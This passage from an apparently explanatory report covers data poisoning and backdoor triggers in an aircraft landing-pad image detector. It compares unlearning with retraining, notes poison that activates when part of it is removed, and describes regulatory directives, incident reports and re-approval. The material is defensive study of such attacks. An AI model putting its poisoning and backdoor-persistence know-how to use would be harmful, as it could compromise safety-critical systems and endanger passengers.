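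In one test, 1,250 poisoned images reduced the classifier's accuracy to 69.6%. Retraining without them raised it to 89.2%, and continued training on clean images raised it to 86.7%. Retraining only the last layers gave 43.3%, and reversing the training steps for the poisoned images reduced accuracy to 10%, which is chance level. Continued training usually failed against attacks on chosen inputs, and a test on clean images would not have revealed this because ordinary accuracy stayed high.

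Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest, with support from simpler models, that poisoned data moves the weights further than clean data does, and in directions that later training on clean data barely affects. Their trigger-based attack was on a language model, and their targeted image attack was aimed at particular photographs, so their evidence about a painted trigger pattern is indirect.

Later work has not settled the matter. *Position* (2026) still cites the finding as current, and *MUBox* (2025) found that results vary greatly with the type of attack. Li and colleagues, however, reported that continued training without the flagged images worked about as well as full retraining.

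An incomplete list of poisoned images makes every repair harder. According to *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026), existing unlearning methods quickly get worse when less than 80% of the corrupted data is known. Schoepf and Foster (2024) point out in *Potion* that retraining can fail too, because the new network can learn the same trigger from the remaining poisoned images. Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which a simple patch backdoor survived retraining after a random half of its poisoned images was removed.

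*Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)* (Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues, 2025) presents an unlearning method for cases where only some of the corrupted data has been identified. The method adds new neurons to the network, steers the effect of the corrupted data into them, and then switches them off. It performed well with anywhere from 10% to 100% of the corrupted data identified, but was tested on only two sets of small images, CIFAR-10 and a set of house numbers.

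Retraining is the better choice for a pad detector because it takes little compute, and either repair produces a changed network that needs approval. If the list is incomplete, the maker can also discard everything from the suspect supplier. If that supplier provided 3,000 of 300,000 images, the dataset shrinks by only 1%. A maker that trained one voting network per supplier could instead remove that supplier's network from the vote, although the smaller group would still need approval.

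The new network needs a full inspection because removing data can activate an attack. *Hidden Poison* describes planted images that have little effect until someone removes some of them.

### Orders, reports and re-approval

An airworthiness directive is a regulator's binding order to correct an unsafe condition in a type of aircraft. It identifies the affected equipment, the required action and the deadline, and an emergency directive can require action before the next flight. A directive for the pad detector would have to identify the exact network file, because two aircraft with identical hardware could carry different versions. It could ban camera-guided landings without describing the trigger pattern. Regulators normally publish directives, so other people could copy the pattern if the directive included a picture of it.

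The operator also has to report what happened. In the EU, it could first report an off-centre landing as an ordinary safety occurrence. Once the maker suspects poisoning, Part-IS also requires a security report if the risk to aviation safety is significant, normally within 72 hours of learning of the problem. A traceback might not be finished by then, so the first report may have to describe a suspicion and a later one the cause. If the safety and security teams do not share their files, both may miss the link between the painted pattern and a labelling firm's images.

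Retraining may take a day, but the maker then has to repeat the data checks, performance tests, conversion and inspection, and the regulator has to review the results. Even changes to conventional software can take a long time to approve. The Boeing 737 MAX, which needed new flight-control software and other changes after two fatal crashes, stayed grounded in the United States for 20 months. A long grounding puts pressure on the operator to accept weaker evidence, but a rushed approval could let through a replacement model with a new, undetected fault.

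A regulator could shorten the wait by agreeing in advance which tests a retrained network must pass. The US Food and Drug Administration does something similar for medical devices that use AI. It can approve a plan for future changes, and changes within that plan need no new application. A plan for pad detectors could let the maker delete data and retrain the network, but not change its design or operating conditions.

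The tests should include simulated approaches with the recovered trigger in view. Checking only whether the network still recognises the deleted images would give weaker evidence. Most of the eight unlearning methods that Pawelczyk and colleagues examined passed a standard test of that kind, but the researchers still found traces of the poison with a more sensitive test.

If the regulator accepts the conventional landing system on its own, aircraft can return to service before the retrained network is ready, but only on clear days, with fewer flights, and only to vertiports with coded markers. Once the network is retrained, it can run on these flights without controlling the aircraft, so engineers can compare its position estimates with those of the approved system on real landings.

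Other makers may have bought images from the same supplier. The maker that found the poisoned files can send them the files' digital fingerprints without sharing the photographs. A fingerprint no longer matches once someone resizes or re-saves the image, so the supplier's name would help the other makers find altered copies.

The maker also has to assume that the attacker has learned from the incident. The Aerospace Industries Association warns that attackers may extract a deployed model and study it to influence future training. If someone has copied the old detector from an aircraft, they could use it to design new poison for the next batch of images, so the maker should check new suppliers and survey flights before training the next version.
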